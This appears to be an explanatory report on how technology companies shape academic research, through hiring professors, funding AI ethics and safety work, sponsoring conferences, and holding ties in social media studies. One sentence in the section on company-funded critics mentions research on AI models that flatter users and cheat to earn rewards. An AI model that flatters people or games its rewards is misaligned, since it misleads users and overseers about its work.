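Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar result using different data and a different comparison. Five years after joining one of the six large companies, researchers published 57 percent fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. They published 46 percent fewer AI papers and 65 percent fewer papers in other areas of computer science, so the move seems to narrow the subjects they publish on as well as reduce their output.

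They estimate that this deprives the public of about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 other computer science papers a year. They assume that the output of the people who left would otherwise have followed the same path as that of people who took university jobs. If those who left had published unusually fast to get hired, the true loss is smaller, and if their output was already rising faster, it is larger. For comparison, Coakley and colleagues counted about 12,000 papers at just five AI conferences in 2024.

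The evidence on quality is less consistent. Jurowetzki and colleagues find that researchers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact after they move to industry. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, a separate study by Jurowetzki, Hain, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found that citations rose only temporarily after a move. Miserocchi and colleagues themselves find that people who join the large companies produce more AI papers that are highly cited, but fewer such papers in other areas, and are more likely to produce no cited work.

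These results may be partly compatible. A company's equipment and reputation could help a few AI papers do very well while most of a researcher's work stays inside the company or attracts little notice. Citations can't measure the value of the unpublished work, which might be large if it goes into a widely used product. But that work is much less useful to an academic who wants to check it or build on it.

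### Second jobs and the way back

Some professors join a company while keeping their university posts. In Gofman and Jin's sample, 70 people did this, a third of all departures. Dual appointments might preserve some teaching and give students access to a company's equipment, but they also leave professors with less time and a second employer whose interests may differ from the university's. Because Gofman and Jin combined full and partial departures, we can't tell from their results whether dual appointments harm students less than full departures do.

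Akcigit and colleagues used payroll records to measure second jobs more broadly. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, while the share among scientists in general did not change. Second jobs in industry supplied 7.6 percent of the AI researchers' earnings in the later period, up from 6.3 percent. The true figures are probably higher because the records omit most consulting. Still, the rise is modest, and second jobs range from a few hours a week to running a corporate laboratory.

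Some professors who leave universities completely later return. About 70 percent of the researchers who moved to industry were still there five years later. As many as 30 percent may have returned to universities, though some of them may instead have dropped out of US employment records. This is the best available measure of how many return, but nearly all the data covers people who left before the current AI boom.

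Many recent departures are officially temporary. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 张 lists several professors who joined AI companies in 2026. One of them, Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says academics on leave should learn things in industry that they can't learn at a university, then return and teach them to students. But he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because it would be hard to give up its resources and go back to supervising students with very little equipment. This is an informed guess, since he knows the people involved, and it can be checked against employment records in a few years.

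Professors well outside computer science are now leaving too. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) reports a rough count by The Atlantic of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. Two professors at Stanford's business school are away this year, and its dean has said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

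Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, as Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Paper counts don't measure the problem these hires create for governments, which need economists who can judge companies' claims about employment. The three will now help companies produce research for government and business leaders. They may remain just as honest and have better data than before, but they can no longer serve as independent experts on their employers, and their field is too small to replace them easily.

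### Those who stay

Academics who stay at universities still deal with companies, but they aren't powerless. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks, who described both resisting industry's interests and using them for their own purposes. This matters because most studies of industry influence treat academics as passive. Interviews are a good way to learn about such tactics, but they are weak evidence of how often the tactics succeed, because professors may prefer to think they are using a company and may not notice which research questions they have stopped asking.

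Staying at a university also has attractions that pay comparisons leave out. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry research jobs allowing publication attract people at salaries roughly 20 percent lower than similar jobs that forbid it. Researchers evidently accept lower pay to be able to publish, and universities can offer that freedom for less than it would cost them to match a company's pay.

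Schneier and Sanders therefore advise universities to raise the pay of doctoral students and postdocs rather than compete for stars. They would also limit pay growth for well-known professors and give credit towards promotion for public work such as advising governments and maintaining free software. They want more projects like Apertus, an open language model built by Swiss public institutions. These measures would help young researchers, who leave at the highest rates, more than professors who want to experiment on the largest models, since Apertus isn't meant to compete with those.

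Departures could also benefit the people left behind. A professor who leaves for Google might help students find jobs or get access to large systems, and one who returns could bring back knowledge that no university course covers. Miserocchi and colleagues cite work by Yue (2024) that suggests professors may continue to produce high-quality research when they collaborate with industry. But studies of departures have measured the losses much better than the gains. They measure the drop in papers and start-ups, and estimate roughly how many professors return. They don't track the students whom former professors helped find jobs, or compare what returning professors teach with what their colleagues teach.

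Some of the losses are just as poorly measured. Gofman and Jin use start-ups to infer a loss of knowledge, but they don't look directly at courses or supervision. The loss of independent expertise is even harder to measure. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what AI companies build. Testing that would mean finding out whether regulators, courts and journalists now struggle to find qualified experts with no industry ties. The answer would matter even if every professor who left produced better research at a company.

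## Company money in AI ethics and safety research

Independent experts matter most when the research is about a company's own products. People who study AI ethics and safety ask, for example, whether a hiring program treats women fairly, or whether a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves. An unwelcome answer can reduce the company's sales or lead to new regulation. Companies pay for much of this research anyway, and nearly every ethics author whose finances the Abdallas could trace had some tie to Big Tech. The significance of a tie depends on the funding terms and on who controls the results, which CVs rarely show. Four episodes since 2019 are better documented.

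### Facebook in Munich and Amazon at the NSF

In January 2019 Facebook put $7.5 million into a centre for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. The university said the money came without obligations or conditions, and Facebook would have no seat on the centre's advisory board. That spring Amazon and the NSF invited proposals for a joint $7.6 million programme on fairness in AI. The NSF would choose the projects through its normal peer review, without Amazon's input.

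Both companies had a direct interest in the subject. The US housing department had charged Facebook with enabling discrimination in housing advertisements, and Amazon was disputing an audit that had found racial and gender bias in its face-recognition service.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected to both arrangements in a 2019 essay for *Nature*, which the Michael Dukakis Institute republished as *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI?*. He thought the Munich gift was too risky, whatever its conditions, because it was large, came from a single company and bore directly on that company's interests. He criticised the NSF for lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process for a programme worth about 0.03 percent of Amazon's 2018 research and development spending. He added that Amazon could still use contractual, technical and organisational means to promote the projects that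 suited it, though he gave no examples.

Benkler wrote before either programme had produced any research, so his case is about risk, and the two programmes carry different risks. In Munich the university controlled the work, but a centre with one donor has to consider who will fund it when the money runs out. An NSF grant holder had no need to please Amazon, but Amazon had helped decide that a public agency would spend money on fairness. A call for research on fairness suits people who want to improve a hiring algorithm better than people who think employers shouldn't use one.

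The Munich institute opened in October 2019, and the NSF and Amazon held further rounds of their competition. A fair test of Benkler's worry would compare what the institute has published about Facebook with what similar institutes without Facebook funding have published about the company.

### Google and the "stochastic parrots" paper

Google employed the researchers and could decide whether their work appeared under its name. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had moved there from Microsoft, led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. They and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about the dangers of ever larger language models, which they called "stochastic parrots". It covered the energy such models use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already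 using language models in its search engine.

The two sides agree on much of what happened. After the team submitted the paper to a conference, Google told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if the company didn't meet her conditions. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

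Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said she had resigned. He also said that the team had submitted the paper for internal review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks before, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

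Dean's criticism of the paper may have been fair, but judging the paper was the job of the conference's reviewers, and they accepted it. According to a note in the published version, some of the seven authors had to remove their names at their employer's request. There is no dispute that Google tried to stop its employees from publishing the paper under their own names, though its motive remains contested.

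Three weeks later Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or classifying people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases Google had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems, which pick what users see next on sites such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from real challenges.

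Reuters also compared drafts of that paper. An early draft mentioned YouTube and raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and contribute to political polarisation. The authors later removed all references to Google products, and the published version described how the systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

This is much stronger evidence than a count of ties, because it includes internal messages, successive drafts and witnesses. It shows that company reviewers changed a paper's account of the company's products, but not how often this happened. Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and the three documented cases could be exceptions or just the ones that reached a journalist.

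In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential files out of the company. It also told its researchers it would revise the review process. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute later that year to do research without Big Tech's involvement.

### The sponsors of an accountability conference

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the best-known meeting on the harms of algorithms, accepted the paper. Google was one of its sponsors, but this evidently hadn't kept an unwelcome paper out of the programme. In March 2021 FAccT suspended the sponsorship in protest at the two dismissals, but it still took money that year from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, according to Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*.

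Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that companies' influence on FAccT is less direct. They say the conference gives companies a reputation for ethics and gives too little room to people harmed by algorithms. They describe its main sponsors as companies, but companies were five of the 11 sponsors they list for 2019 and six of the 11 for 2021. The other six in 2019 were foundations or similar funders. Companies may still have given most of the money, but the paper doesn't report the amounts.

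Company staff also help to run FAccT. Young and colleagues counted at least nine people from technology firms on its steering committee. Microsoft sponsored the 2022 meeting and named nine steering committee members on its page about the event, so the count for all companies was probably higher (Microsoft, 2022). The same page listed 17 accepted papers and a keynote speaker. Some of these people also have university posts, and a few are well-known critics of the industry.

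The main case in the paper is an audit of Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Applicants play short games, and the software scores how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined the source code to see whether it met the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines. Under this rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If half of the male applicants pass, for example, at least 40 percent of the women should. The researchers found that the software met this standard, and they published the audit at FAccT in 2021.

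Pymetrics funded the work and agreed on the questions with the auditors in advance. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed this and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or results. But FAccT's reviewers judged papers without seeing the authors' names, and the conference didn't yet require full funding disclosures at the review stage, so the reviewers may not have known about the company's involvement. Wilson also sat on FAccT's executive committee at the time.

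The stronger objection to the audit is to its scope, since nobody has shown that its result was wrong. A program can pass the four-fifths rule and still be poor at predicting who will do a job well, and the rule as the guidelines define it doesn't cover disabled applicants. Pymetrics nevertheless advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues say that the company used the paper's acceptance at FAccT in this way, but the company post they cite dates from May 2020, ten months before the conference, so it is better evidence of the marketing than of any use of the acceptance.

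Young and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. This is a reasonable guess, and it could be tested if auditors publicly registered each audit before starting it. Young and colleagues disclose that they have ties of their own, since one of them had recently been an intern at Microsoft and they know the founder of a company that competes with Pymetrics.

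Other people at FAccT shared some of these worries. Laufer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 60 authors, reviewers and organisers for *Four Years of FAccT*, and industry influence was one of the main themes in the responses about the conference. One respondent thought that some questions are hard to ask inside companies. The survey was anonymous and small, so it is better evidence of what the concerns are than of how common they are.

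### What sponsors get at larger conferences

Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* looks at the 25 leading computer science conferences, including NeurIPS, which ranks near the top. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind were among the ten organisations that sponsored the most of these conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 25 frequent donors listed, only the NSF was not a company. It supported five conferences, typically with $15,000 to $25,000 each.

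Top conference sponsors often gave more than $50,000. In 2021, a gift of that size to CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, came with 34 benefits. Top sponsors could get exhibition space, private meeting rooms and databases of attendees who were interested in jobs. Most of these benefits help with recruitment, and none gives a company a say over which papers are accepted.

Princeton CITP argues that corporate sponsors' money and presence affect which work gains prestige, though it doesn't allege that sponsors choose papers. Its example is Birhane and colleagues' study of machine learning's values, which NeurIPS rejected in 2021. One rejection is weak evidence, since the conference turns down about three-quarters of submissions. FAccT, which also has corporate sponsors, published the study the following year.

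Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who has helped to run several conferences, commented under the article that it showed no actual control by companies. At the conferences he knew, registration fees covered the essentials and company money paid for extras such as student travel grants, so the meetings could survive without it. He also argued that companies have hired so many professors that academics may be setting the companies' research agenda. Another commenter pointed out that companies spend far more on hiring researchers than on sponsorship. Both are probably right that sponsorship is a minor channel of influence, but travel grants may be essential to the students who depend on them.

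The article's title also claims more than its data show, because a list of sponsors doesn't reveal what share of a conference's budget they cover. Its safeguards would be useful even so. Conferences would:

- publish each sponsor's contribution and what it gets in return, early enough for speakers to withdraw
- decide in advance which companies' money they won't accept
- bar sponsors from any say over content or speakers
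- keep any one company, or industry as a whole, from dominating the sponsors and organisers
- discuss the funding openly at the meeting itself

FAccT had already adopted part of this. Under its revised policy, sponsors pay into a general fund and have no say in the programme. EAAMO, a smaller conference on algorithms and access to opportunity, has a similar rule and reserves the right to return money from an unsuitable donor. In 2022, FAccT also began asking authors to disclose their funding in detail. Young and colleagues welcomed this but wanted a registry of research funding for the whole field, a larger role for activists, and open debates in the main programme.

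In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) kept corporate sponsorship on the grounds that it lowers the cost of attending, but acknowledged that it raises concerns about the conference's independence. Microsoft had listed Barocas as a steering committee member the year before. FAccT (2023) checked other conferences' rules and found sponsor guidelines at NeurIPS but no policy at CHI or ICML.

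### Nvidia's computing time for UK safety research

In a release carried by Targeted News Service, Nvidia announced on 13 October 2026 what it called a "compute donation valued at $250 million" for research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The company will provide about $50 million of computing time a year for five years, but no cash.

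The computing time will come from British cloud companies that belong to Nvidia's partner network and run its chips. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reports that Nvidia had not yet chosen the providers or agreed commercial terms, and that nobody had signed a contract. The value is therefore hard to judge. If the $250 million assumes a list price of $4 an hour, but a large customer could negotiate $2.50, the same time would cost about $156 million.

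Most of the donated time is for the wider safety research community, and the rest is for Imperial College London and two new laboratories: BOLD, led by Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. Nvidia didn't disclose the split, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). More than a week later, Imperial still hadn't said which of its projects would benefit, according to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026).

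The announcement does not specify who will allocate the computing time or whether Nvidia can see or delay results. These terms matter because part of the work will use two Nvidia products: OpenShell, software for running agents, and Sentry, a reference design. Researchers who test them may find flaws that Nvidia would rather fix quietly. They may also make Nvidia's tools standard in agent safety research simply because their computing time is on Nvidia's machines.

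BOLD and SOFAIR have some protection from this. The British government had already promised them up to £60 million over six years, and the donation doesn't replace that money. They could use the government money for work that Nvidia's offer doesn't suit, if they can get computing power elsewhere. That may be difficult in the UK, where the publicly funded supercomputer Isambard-AI also runs on Nvidia chips.

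Nvidia's position also differs from Google's in 2020. Nvidia mostly sells hardware, and many of the agents that researchers will test come from other companies, so an alarming result about a chatbot wouldn't necessarily hurt Nvidia. It has more to lose from the conclusion that the world should build fewer or smaller AI systems.

### What companies and universities publish on safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined the topics of 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). An OpenAI model classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, based on their titles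 and abstracts.

Strauss and colleagues divided credit for joint papers by author. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. This gave the universities 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' output and 12 percent of the universities', so companies did not neglect the subject as a whole.

Company papers concentrated on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its makers intend, and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities produced most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues worry most about what happens after release, when millions of people use a model in ways that its developers didn't test. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight risky uses or problems, and found them in only 4 percent of company papers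 and 6 percent of university papers.

Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives these rates:

| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
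| Commercial uses, including advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Universities published much more than companies on medicine and misinformation, but companies published twice as often as universities on accuracy. The two groups published about equally on effects on behaviour. This doesn't fit well with the idea that companies simply avoid embarrassing topics. Made-up facts are embarrassing, but companies have a commercial reason to study them because these errors make products worse, whereas spam and disinformation mostly harm people other than the paying customer.

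The counts are rough. A search for "finance" also picks up papers on using language models in banking, and only 18 percent of the finance papers were classed as safety research. Several rows depend on fewer than ten company papers. The study also can't distinguish between companies that ignore a problem and companies that study it privately. Companies have logs of real conversations and use them to fix their models, but they have little reason to publish what they find, since it could help a competitor or a plaintiff. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may now be holding back research for competitive reasons.

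Universities' figure is low for a different reason, most likely that they can't get the data. Outsiders have to rely on press reports of incidents and on a few published sets of chat logs, some of them old.

Companies may not choose research topics for commercial reasons alone. Strauss and colleagues point out that much alignment research grew out of a concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which leads people to study the model itself instead of its everyday use. Researchers with that concern helped build some of these companies and also work at universities, so the choice of topics may reflect their beliefs as much as money. The study also has a connection to industry, since one of its authors, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company with an interest in how AI developers treat copyright.

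### Access to systems, and money for critics

Companies' defenders reply that nobody can study a system properly without access to it. The Pymetrics auditors saw source code and design details that the company normally keeps secret. A fully independent team would have had to test the system with made-up applicants and guess at the rest. If researchers refused all cooperation, only the company's own staff could study some questions.

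Companies have also paid for research that criticises them. Anthropic's researchers have published on models that flatter users and models that cheat to earn rewards, both faults in the kind of product Anthropic sells. At the 2020 FAccT meeting, Google's ethics team rented a venue for a fair where groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition held workshops. Young and colleagues call this the conference's most successful attempt so far to include activists, but say it also made Google look radical. Google also paid the salaries of several people who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper.

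These examples are good evidence that company-funded researchers can be critical. The Google examples also show how quickly this can end, since the ethics team had lost both its leaders little more than a year after the fair. Dietterich, who approves of companies that fund contentious work, advises researchers to be ready to lose the money. He wants universities to state clearly that the sponsor has no role in directing the research, and to set up an advisory committee to evaluate the results.

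Researchers can be given the access they need without letting companies choose who gets it. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships often give a company the right to approve publications, and Young and colleagues make a similar complaint about non-disclosure agreements. Benkler wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers through protected databases. Strauss and colleagues propose a graded version, in which verified academics would see limited samples of a system's records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that took part would get some protection from lawsuits over what the records revealed, but would have to accept that others might find and publish problems before they did.

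## Undisclosed ties in social media research

Meta, Google and Microsoft fund much AI research and also own Facebook, YouTube and LinkedIn. The companies keep most of these sites' data private, along with the ranking algorithms that determine what people see, so academics often need a company's help to find out whether the sites mislead voters or harm teenagers. These academics' ties to companies are better documented than those of AI researchers, because one team has studied editors and reviewers at leading journals as well as authors.

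### Ties missing from the papers

For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Joseph Bak-Coleman, Jevin West, Cailin O'Connor and Carl Bergstrom collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals. They searched public records for funding, employment or joint work that tied these authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted a tie as "disclosable" if it fell within the period covered by the journal's rules on competing interests, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

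| Evidence of a tie | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| An author gives a company affiliation | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| The paper mentions a tie anywhere | 20% |
| Public records show a disclosable tie | 49% |

The gap between 49 and 20 percent presumably explains the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), which comes from *Science*'s news report. Hardly any authors made a conflict statement at the AI conferences of the late 2010s. In the social media research, most authors did, but many of their statements were incomplete. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent, or about 95, had a disclosable tie.

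"Disclosable" ties vary widely, however. The most common was joint work, followed by funding, and employment was rare. A professor who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher is counted the same as one whose laboratory depends on Meta's funding, even if the new paper is about Twitter. Many academics probably don't think of a former co-author as a competing interest. According to Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), Bak-Coleman himself told *Science* that journals should audit their past papers and correct those where the omission "did breach a journal's criteria", which leaves open how many did.

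In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, the same four researchers attribute most omissions to custom. They found authors who disclosed company funding but still declared no competing interests, which suggests those authors weren't trying to hide anything.

The search also missed many ties. The team could compare public records with CVs for the journals' academic editors, and the records included only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts are even harder to find. So the true share of papers with a tie is probably above 49 percent, though the share with a tie that most people would find worrying could be well below that.

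Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose their own industry ties. West worked on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, and he and Bergstrom belong to a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft. The team has not released its data because it would identify individuals, so other researchers can't easily check how a particular paper was classified.

### A few well-connected researchers, and their editors

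Only 21 percent of authors had a disclosable tie, but 49 percent of papers had at least one such author. Bak-Coleman's team measured the length of these ties in "company-years", so three years of funding from or joint work with each of two companies counts as six. The average author had 1.27 company-years and one had 33. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the total.

Authors with three or more papers in the sample usually had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Companies may seek out prominent researchers, or access to company data may make researchers prominent. People who publish more also have more co-authors, which alone makes it more likely that one of them works at Google. The team doesn't claim to know which explanation matters most.

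Eighty academic editors had handled 167 of the papers. Of these editors, 34 percent had a disclosable tie, and those with ties handled 35 percent of the 167 papers. None of the papers mentioned the editor's tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that editors were nearly twice as likely as authors to have a tie, but the team searched the editors' CVs and not the authors'. Since public records showed so little of the editors' funding, the extra search could account for much of the difference.

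They also found that 11 percent of the papers handled by editors with ties, or only about six papers, came from the editor's own recent co-authors, while editors without ties handled none from theirs. Editors should normally step aside in such cases, whoever pays for the research.

### Do four in five papers have a tie?

Journals rarely name their reviewers, but 49 of the papers listed 82 who had agreed to be identified. The team found recent ties for 29.9 percent of them, or about 25 people. These reviewers may have told the editors about the ties privately.

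From this the team estimated how many papers have a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. It reports 194 papers with a known tie through an author or editor, which leaves 101. If each of those had two reviewers, and each reviewer had a 29.9 percent chance of a tie, then:

chance that at least one reviewer has a tie = 1 − (1 − 0.299)² = 0.51

About 51 of the 101 papers would have a reviewer with a tie, bringing the total to 245 of 295, or 83 percent. The published estimate is 79.9 percent, with an interval from 74 to 85 percent.

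The small difference may come from an error in the number 194, which is 66 percent of all 295 papers. The 66 percent seems to describe only the 167 papers with academic editors. Applying it to those papers, and the authors' rate of 49 percent to the other 128, gives about 173 known cases. With that number, the same calculation gives 79.7 percent, almost exactly the published figure.

The calculation's assumptions matter more than the error in it. Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't, and 82 people is a small sample. The calculation also assumes that a paper is equally likely to get a reviewer with ties whether or not its authors have them. Editors who know the field might look for independent reviewers, or might not be able to find any.

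Even if the estimate is right, it sounds more alarming than it should. A typical paper in the sample has about four authors, plus an editor and two reviewers. If one in five researchers had a tie and all seven people were chosen at random, 79 percent of papers would involve at least one person with a tie (1 − 0.8⁷). Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that at most one paper in five is likely to be independent of industry influence, but they estimated only how often someone with a tie was involved.

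### More work on users than on platforms

The team sorted the papers into five topics based on their shared references. If company ties made no difference to topic, roughly half the papers on each topic should have had such ties. Ties were more common than that in papers on how people share misinformation and less common in papers on "platform dynamics". There were also nearly twice as many papers on misinformation as on platform dynamics.

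A platform benefits if people blame its users for the spread of false stories. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* compares research on users' behavior to the carbon footprint research that fossil fuel companies sponsored, which drew attention to consumers' choices. Google, Facebook and Twitter have all funded or assisted studies of labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing false stories. The labels may help, and the studies may be sound, but they don't test whether the platforms' ranking algorithms spread false stories.

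The pattern can't show whether companies redirected researchers or chose people who already studied users. It also doesn't fully fit the theory. Ties were about as common as expected in mental health research, where platforms have a lot to lose. The words that set the "platform dynamics" papers apart were about network structure, so some of those papers may have little to do with how companies design their products.

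Companies can also steer researchers towards studying users by choosing which data to release. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes how platforms once gave academics fairly generous access to posts, but rarely to the algorithms or to what each person saw. Most platforms have since withdrawn that access. X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, took almost two years to deliver data. Researchers had already written several papers before anyone noticed that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings were known.

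In a more recent project, Meta is sharing data about teenagers with four laboratories through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit. The laboratories are not allowed to request the content that the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for others. There are good privacy reasons to withhold this content, but without it the project's researchers will not be able to replicate that finding.

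### Meta's election studies

In the most ambitious collaboration so far, Meta worked with 17 outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election to test how Facebook and Instagram affected users' politics. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics. In some of the experiments, volunteers temporarily stopped using the platforms or saw their feeds in a different order.

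UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* sets out the formal terms of the research partnership with Meta. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project for three years, described how those terms worked in practice.

| | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
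| Money | Took no payment | Paid for the study |
| Design | Proposed questions and methods | Could refuse for legal, privacy or practical reasons |
| Data | Checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen | Kept the raw data on individuals |
| Writing | Had the final say | Could not censor findings |

Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed 41 people. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but didn't recommend the project as a model because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims the academics had full independence throughout.

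According to Wagner, Meta wouldn't let the academics invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation. When one team asked for data on who follows whom, Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have supplied network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him, though, that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

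Meta's researchers also suggested finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to show large effects. This order made practical sense, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals favour them. But as a result, headlines about the first four papers, published in July 2023, largely cleared Facebook. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to the evidence that its platforms' key features did not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that nobody serious had claimed they did, and *Science* also objected to Clegg's account.

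The project had real safeguards against company pressure. The academics had their own press team and stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out, and some were long-standing critics of the company. However, only people who had already worked with Social Science One could join, so Meta had in effect vetted the pool. By Bak-Coleman's definition, the project also gave each of these unpaid academics a new tie to Meta.

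### A news feed that changed during the experiment

One of the first four papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic news feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less material from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one, which made the algorithm appear to protect against misinformation.

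But the algorithm wasn't working as usual, because Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned these measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Facebook data and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 percent lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months.

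A rough calculation shows how much the measures could matter. If the chronological feed scores 100 for untrustworthy content, the algorithmic feed scores 59. Suppose the measures reduced the algorithm's score by 24 percent from 3 November onwards, a little over half of the experiment. Without them, the algorithm would have scored about 68, which is still better than the chronological feed, but its advantage would have been 32 percent instead of 41. This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false stories after the election could also have affected the figures.

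The measures also limit the study's findings on polarisation. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually calm version of the algorithm, so it can't show how the ordinary version affects people's opinions. Bagchi and colleagues can't show this either, because they had no data on opinions.

In Guess and colleagues' partial defence, their original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta told *Science* that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time, according to a commentary published by ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Neither answer explains why the paper left the measures out. *Science*'s editors thought the problem serious enough for an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports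 that they wanted to qualify the paper's conclusions more prominently than a critical letter would. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, part of a later exchange with members of the project, adds that nobody can replicate findings that depend on Meta's own systems for classifying content.

The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. A company that knows about an experiment could improve its feed until the experiment ends. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and the unrest around the election was reason enough for emergency measures. But outsiders couldn't have ruled out that Meta changed its feed because of the experiment. Even the critics relied on data that Meta supplied and has not updated since 2022.

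Researchers are trying to avoid this dependence. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) discusses an experiment that reordered people's feeds without the platform's cooperation. The reordering changed how they felt about political opponents. Tucker, who had led the Meta project, co-wrote the commentary.

### Does disclosure help?

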